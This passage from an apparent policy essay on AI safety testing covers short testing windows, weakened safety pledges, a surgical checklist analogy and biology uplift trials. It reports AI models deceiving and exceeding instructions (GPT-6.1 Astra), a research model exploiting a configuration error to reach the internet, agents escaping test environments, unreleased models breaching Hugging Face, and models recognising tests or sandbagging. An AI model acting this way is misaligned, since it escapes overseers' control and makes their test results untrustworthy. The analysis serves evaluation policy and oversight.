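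| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Testing times have not fallen steadily. METR had one week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 half a year later, and two weeks with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout. The list leaves out models whose developers didn't publish the length of testing, and nobody knows whether those testers had more time or less. It is therefore better evidence that some testing periods are very short than that such periods are becoming more common.

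None of the ten reaches the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Preparation also takes up part of any window, which makes the shortfall in testing time proportionally larger. If a tester needs two days to set up, a 20-day window leaves 18 days for testing and a three-day window leaves one.

Apollo Research, for example, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Declining to give an opinion is more useful than passing a model after a hurried look, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's assessment.

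The time between test results and release also matters. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and shared preliminary results on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on those results.

Last-minute changes can also keep outside testers from checking the version that is released. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking shortly before launch, and its own red teaming found that the final version blocked every serious attack OpenAI had verified. But the UK institute couldn't properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the protections work. Another week of testing might have settled whether they do.

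Testers need access as well as time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. Two weeks with this much access may well be more useful than four weeks of only sending prompts. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

Developers could also start external testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can cause harm long before its release. Testing during training would also reduce the commercial pressure, since it delays the release only if it takes longer than the training or finds a problem. But testers would be examining an unfinished model and would still have to check the final one.

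### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers wrote early safety frameworks partly to escape the race. A company that publicly promises to stop at a certain level of danger gives its competitors a reason to expect caution, which raises p in the example. Several of the largest developers have since weakened these promises.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

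Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also warned that the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework of the same month, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. By that standard, a competitor's earlier release can make Meta's model look less dangerous, because Meta's model is no longer the only way to get the ability.

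In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and ability to study the best models.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes "moving the goalposts" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

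The companies have a point that a pause by one developer does little for public safety if four others release equally dangerous models the same month. But an exception that any competitor can trigger is likely to be used, and the least careful company could then set the standard for all the others. If a developer has nine competitors and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

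A conditional promise could also encourage more testing. A developer could promise to test for four weeks as long as its main competitors did the same, and to let an outsider check. This would give each company more reason to wait. The clauses in the published frameworks instead set out when a company may do less.

### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that competition doesn't always override safety testing comes from August and September 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

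On 14 August, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made a pause on its own most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its two-week training pause four days later, and Anthropic didn't join it. In the terms of the example, OpenAI accepted being late alone, at least for a while.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level and reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

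OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the released model caused unintended harm in 3.4% of deliberately difficult workplace tasks, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the delay, because OpenAI had also changed earlier stages of training. The company also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Even with the extra weeks, OpenAI had to correct some of the card's health scores on 22 September because it had set up those evaluations wrongly.

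OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, and confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These results came from alignment tests, not from tests for weapons or hacking. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

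OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of safety at each stage and accepts that this slows its releases.

A test result therefore stopped a leading developer from selling a finished model, which we would not expect if developers were simply racing each other. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI gave up only an upgrade and still had a new flagship to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models in the third week after that. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed". A model that lies about its work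 or exceeds its instructions might also have sold badly or led to expensive mistakes. A company in the same position might be less willing to hold back a model that behaved well for customers but gave too much help with a virus.

Other pressures pushed OpenAI towards caution. Several of its senior safety staff had left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. In November California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments. Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

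OpenAI now wants its competitors to accept the same limits. On 30 November its leaders proposed that developers agree on how capable AI may become relative to people, and that each show it has enough safeguards before passing the next threshold. They argued that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI would benefit if its competitors slowed down, but so would every company in an assurance game. The proposal's greater weakness is that it doesn't settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a check, few developers could be 83% sure that the others would comply.

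### How quickly other developers catch up

An agreement among the leading developers would also have to deal with companies that follow close behind them. Training gets cheaper as researchers find better methods and chips improve, so a later developer can reach an old ability with a smaller budget:

**years to catch up = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)**

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of reaching that ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's current ability in about 18 months, and one with a hundredth in about three years.

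The best open-weight developers are catching up faster than this. As the previous section described, the UK institute found two of them only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, they fall only 1.6- to 2.4-fold in that time. So efficiency alone would let a developer catch up this quickly only if it already had about half the leader's budget.

Distillation from the leaders' models is probably part of the explanation. Followers also learn from published research and from seeing that something is possible. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI predicts that advanced hacking ability won't stay with a few American companies for long.

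The institute's figure covers only hacking, and open-weight models may be further behind in other fields. It also compares models that outsiders can use. A leading developer may have had a model with the same ability for months before releasing one, which would give it more time to test than the gap between public models would indicate.

### Early warning or a head start for the careless

When open-weight models trail the leaders by only a few months, everyone can use the leaders' test results to anticipate what those models will soon be able to do. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September 2026. If the lag in hacking stays at four to seven months, open-weight models with similar skill will appear between January and April 2027. These dates are a rough guess, because the estimate of the lag is based on two models and Astra's improvement may be unusually hard to copy.

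Defenders can use those months to find and report software flaws. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and began reporting them to its maintainers. It also planned to give security teams wider access to Astra's hacking skills so they could find other flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A test built for Astra would also be ready for the followers by the time they caught up.

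Other preparations take longer. An uplift trial that reuses an existing design could fit eight weeks of laboratory work into a four-month lag. But Active Site needed more than a year to design and prepare its trial. Researchers who waited for a leading developer's warning before starting to design a new trial would finish after the open-weight models had arrived.

The pessimistic reading is that dangerous abilities reach the developers least likely to test for them. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safeguards don't carry over to an open-weight model with the same skill, and a criminal who can choose between the two will use the one without safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release some of the strongest open-weight models, had published no such tests of their flagship models by June 2026.

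Followers also make it harder for a leader to wait. A two-week pause uses up about 7% of a seven-month lead and 12% of a four-month one. If the leaders paused for six months, the most capable models on the market could come from companies that publish no safety tests. This is less likely if the followers learn mainly by distilling the leaders' newest models, because they would then slow down too. A company with its own methods and enough chips would keep its pace.

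A leading developer's test can serve as an early warning by showing that a dangerous ability is now possible and roughly when others will have it. But finding out which followers' models have it requires testing those models. In the earlier example, setting up and running a shared test cost $9,000, so expense is a weak excuse for an open-weight developer to skip it.

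## Whether the tests that spread find what they should

A developer can run a shared test for a few thousand dollars and still learn little about its model. Hospitals had a similar experience with surgical checklists, which cost almost nothing and spread around the world within a few years of a striking early study. A much larger study then found little benefit.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals, then in 101

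The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges and needles.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist, which took between a week and a month, and 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader, a full-time data collector and the support of its management.

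From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals, one ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after. Yet across more than 215,000 operations, the risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed, at 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

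Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the surgical checklist probably failed to help patients because it "was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Researchers who watched operations in Britain found that teams followed the part before surgery 55% of the time and the part after surgery only 9% of the time. A Dutch study found complete checklists for 39% of operations. Ontario's hospitals reported their own completion figures, often relying on a nurse who recorded whether the team had finished the list.

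Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, made further objections in *When checklists work and when they don't*. Ontario had not required team training, and about 20% of the procedures were eye operations, which almost never kill the patient, so a moderate improvement would have been hard to detect. He contrasted Ontario with a programme in 74 American veterans' hospitals, which gave staff a day of team training and reduced deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals.

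The Ontario researchers replied that the original result was too good to be true. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) points out that halving deaths is a larger effect than all the checklist's parts should have together. Studies that compare patients before and after a change also tend to exaggerate its benefits. At one hospital in the 2009 data, teams carried out all six measured safety steps in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist arrived, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may explain this, or staff may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

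Ontario's data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist is very unlikely to have halved the odds there, but an 18% fall is just within the range. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues' *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, a later randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, provides stronger evidence. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in the trial, and deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, though the fall in deaths could have been chance. The checklist therefore probably helps when teams use it properly, but less than the first study suggested.

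Using the checklist properly is expensive, even though it is only a sheet of paper. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape said a state should spend $10 million to introduce this one practice, because surgeons have to learn to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. Ontario could count completed checklists, but it had no measure of whether people felt that responsibility.

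### How an AI test can become a ticked box

A rule that every developer must run "a biology evaluation" would have the same weakness. A developer could ask its model 50 questions once each, with the safety filters switched on, and report that it had complied.

Readers often can't tell how good a published test was. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, write that developers' reports frequently leave out basic details of their methods. They propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, with a three-page template. A developer would have to give, among other things:

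- the exact version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were on
- how many times it ran the test
- which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

If some of this could help an attacker, the developer would show it to an independent body, which would confirm it publicly.

A small company with good records could fill in this template in a day or two. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could complete the template honestly even if its test was poor. But a buyer or regulator could then see that the test was poor, which was not possible from Ontario's compliance figures.

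AI tests are also easier to verify than surgical checklists, because a regulator can run the same questions on the same model, while nobody can repeat an operation to see whether the team counted the sponges. If a regulator rechecked a random 10% of models, it would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching, within a year, a developer that released five models a year and invented all its results. Rechecking would work well for question sets but badly for uplift trials, which are too slow and expensive to repeat.

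### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

By mid-2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. The $1.9 million Active Site trial tested whether using the models helped beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports that using them gave no significant advantage on the trial's core tasks.

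The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

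The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. They stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models seemed to help a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also more likely to complete each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

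The gap between the written tests and the laboratory exists partly because experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

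The trial is much weaker evidence that models are safe. So few people finished the core tasks that, even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. The trial of the newer Claude Mythos Preview found a significant benefit, though only in written protocols.

The written tests overstated how much help a beginner would get, so a high score is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of danger. A low score is more useful, because a model that can't answer questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide someone through it, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw out what it knows. For a cheap first check, false alarms are better than missed dangers, because a more expensive test can correct them before release.

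### Scores that change with the answer format

The results of cheap behavioural tests can also depend on the format of the questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. The measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the test.

The direction of the gap also varied by test. Without the list, models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They scored 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test, which Gringras included for comparison. A computer program extracted the chosen answer when models had the list, while an AI model judged their free answers when they didn't. The gap therefore comes partly from the grading and doesn't mean the model itself became safer.

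The answer format matters if a law or contract sets a pass mark. If the pass mark for bias were 90%, a model that scored 87% with a list of answers would fail. If removing the list raised its score by the average amount, it would get about 92% and pass. A developer that could choose the format would have a reason to remove the list, so a rule with a pass mark also has to specify the format and the grading method.

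Gringras also tested six models inside three kinds of scaffold, in 60,112 graded attempts. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because it dropped the list of answers. The effect varied widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

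This gives companies that build on another developer's model one more reason to run their own tests. They also can't rely on a single number that combines several tests. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a number at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data were consistent with almost any value up to 0.88. The study covered bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusals, so it is not direct evidence about tests for weapons or hacking. But those tests also use different formats and graders, and someone would have to check how much these affect the results.

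### Models that recognise a test

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models recognise tests and behave differently in them, and are also starting to cheat more. Evaluators have to work out how a model would behave when it doesn't think anyone is watching.

Passing a safety test means less when some models can recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models would misbehave in real use. A good test catches nine of the ten and passes the 90 that behave well, so one of the 91 models that pass is bad, or 1.1%. Now suppose five of the ten bad models recognise the test. The test still catches 90% of the other five, or 4.5 on average, so about 5.8% of the models that pass are bad. If all ten recognise the test, 10% of the models that pass are bad, the same as with no testing.

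A failed test is still informative, because a model that deceives its user during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. Developers should therefore act on bad results from automated red teaming but be cautious about taking reassurance from good ones.

Popular tests may be the easiest for models to recognise, because descriptions of them end up in the text that later models train on. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new situations, using records of real work or examining a model's internal activity, but each of these takes more skill or access than running a free program. A model that recognises a test of ability could also deliberately do badly on it. Models are much less likely to hide an ability by accident, so this is mainly a concern for models capable enough to plan it.

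### Risks that arise before release

In January 2025 the evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before release is too late for some of the worst risks, because a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Spies or criminals could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue aims that nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. Crash tests, by contrast, can wait until a car is nearly ready for sale because a car in the factory endangers few people.

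Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can withdraw a model from customers or stop its staff from using it, but the model can be stolen for as long as the company stores it. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and avoid building one they can't handle safely. At a minimum, METR says, they should test for dangerous abilities before staff use the model widely. It also recommends stronger security, monitoring of internal use and better protection for whistleblowers.

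On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused that month's breach of Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. The breach harmed another company before OpenAI had released the models, so a decision not to release them would have come too late to prevent it.

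But testing before release still matters for preventing misuse by outsiders. A model that caused no trouble inside the company could help thousands of criminals once they had access to it. METR agrees that pre-release testing can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime or learning how to make weapons, and calls it probably necessary but not sufficient.

The importance of METR's argument depends on what a developer is building. When a leading developer has the most capable model in the world, its internal use of that model may be the first time anyone faces a new danger. Theft of a small company's model adds little risk if anyone can already download several better ones. But if the small company's model is open-weight and unusually good at something dangerous, release is the most important moment because it is irreversible. Tests at release are therefore worth spreading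 to smaller developers, even though these tests are no longer enough for the largest.

### Who should run which test

The table divides the tests according to how well they work in ordinary hands and what could go wrong.

| Test | Who should run it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets on dangerous knowledge | Every developer of general-purpose models | High scores exaggerate practical help |
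| Wrong answers, bias and refusals | Every developer, and companies that build products | The score may hold only for the set-up tested |
| Automated red teaming | Every developer | A pass means less if the model recognises the test |
| Long hacking tests | A few testers with secure environments | The test itself can cause harm |
| Uplift trials | A few laboratories, on representative models | Slow, and out of date within about a year |
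| Tests for hidden aims | Leading developers and specialists, starting during training | Testers need deep access to the model |

The first three tests are cheap, do little damage if someone runs them badly, and are easy for others to repeat. A start-up should run them on its model in the form customers will use, keep the records, and publish the method with the score. It would still need an institute or evaluator to run tests whose questions have to stay secret.

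Hacking tests are the tests that should most clearly be left to specialists. OpenAI has far more money and security staff than a typical start-up, and its models still got out. If a law made hundreds of small developers run long hacking tests on capable models, some would run them on badly protected computers, and the testing could cause the attacks it was meant to prevent. Simple question sets and short puzzles in a closed environment are much safer, and they can identify the models that need testing by a specialist.

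Uplift trials also need specialists because they require many participants. Even with 153 people, Active Site's trial had too few successes to give a firm answer, so if 50 companies each ran a trial with ten people, the results would mostly be noise. A large shared trial of several models would be more informative.

This arrangement depends on the cheap question sets flagging the right models for specialists to examine. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which five are dangerous. If the question sets flag all five and 20 harmless ones, specialists have to examine 25 models, about a year's work for one team at the pace METR managed with Mythos 5.1. If the question sets miss one of the five, that model passes and goes on sale. Specialists should therefore also test a few randomly chosen models that passed, to find out how often the question sets miss dangerous ones.
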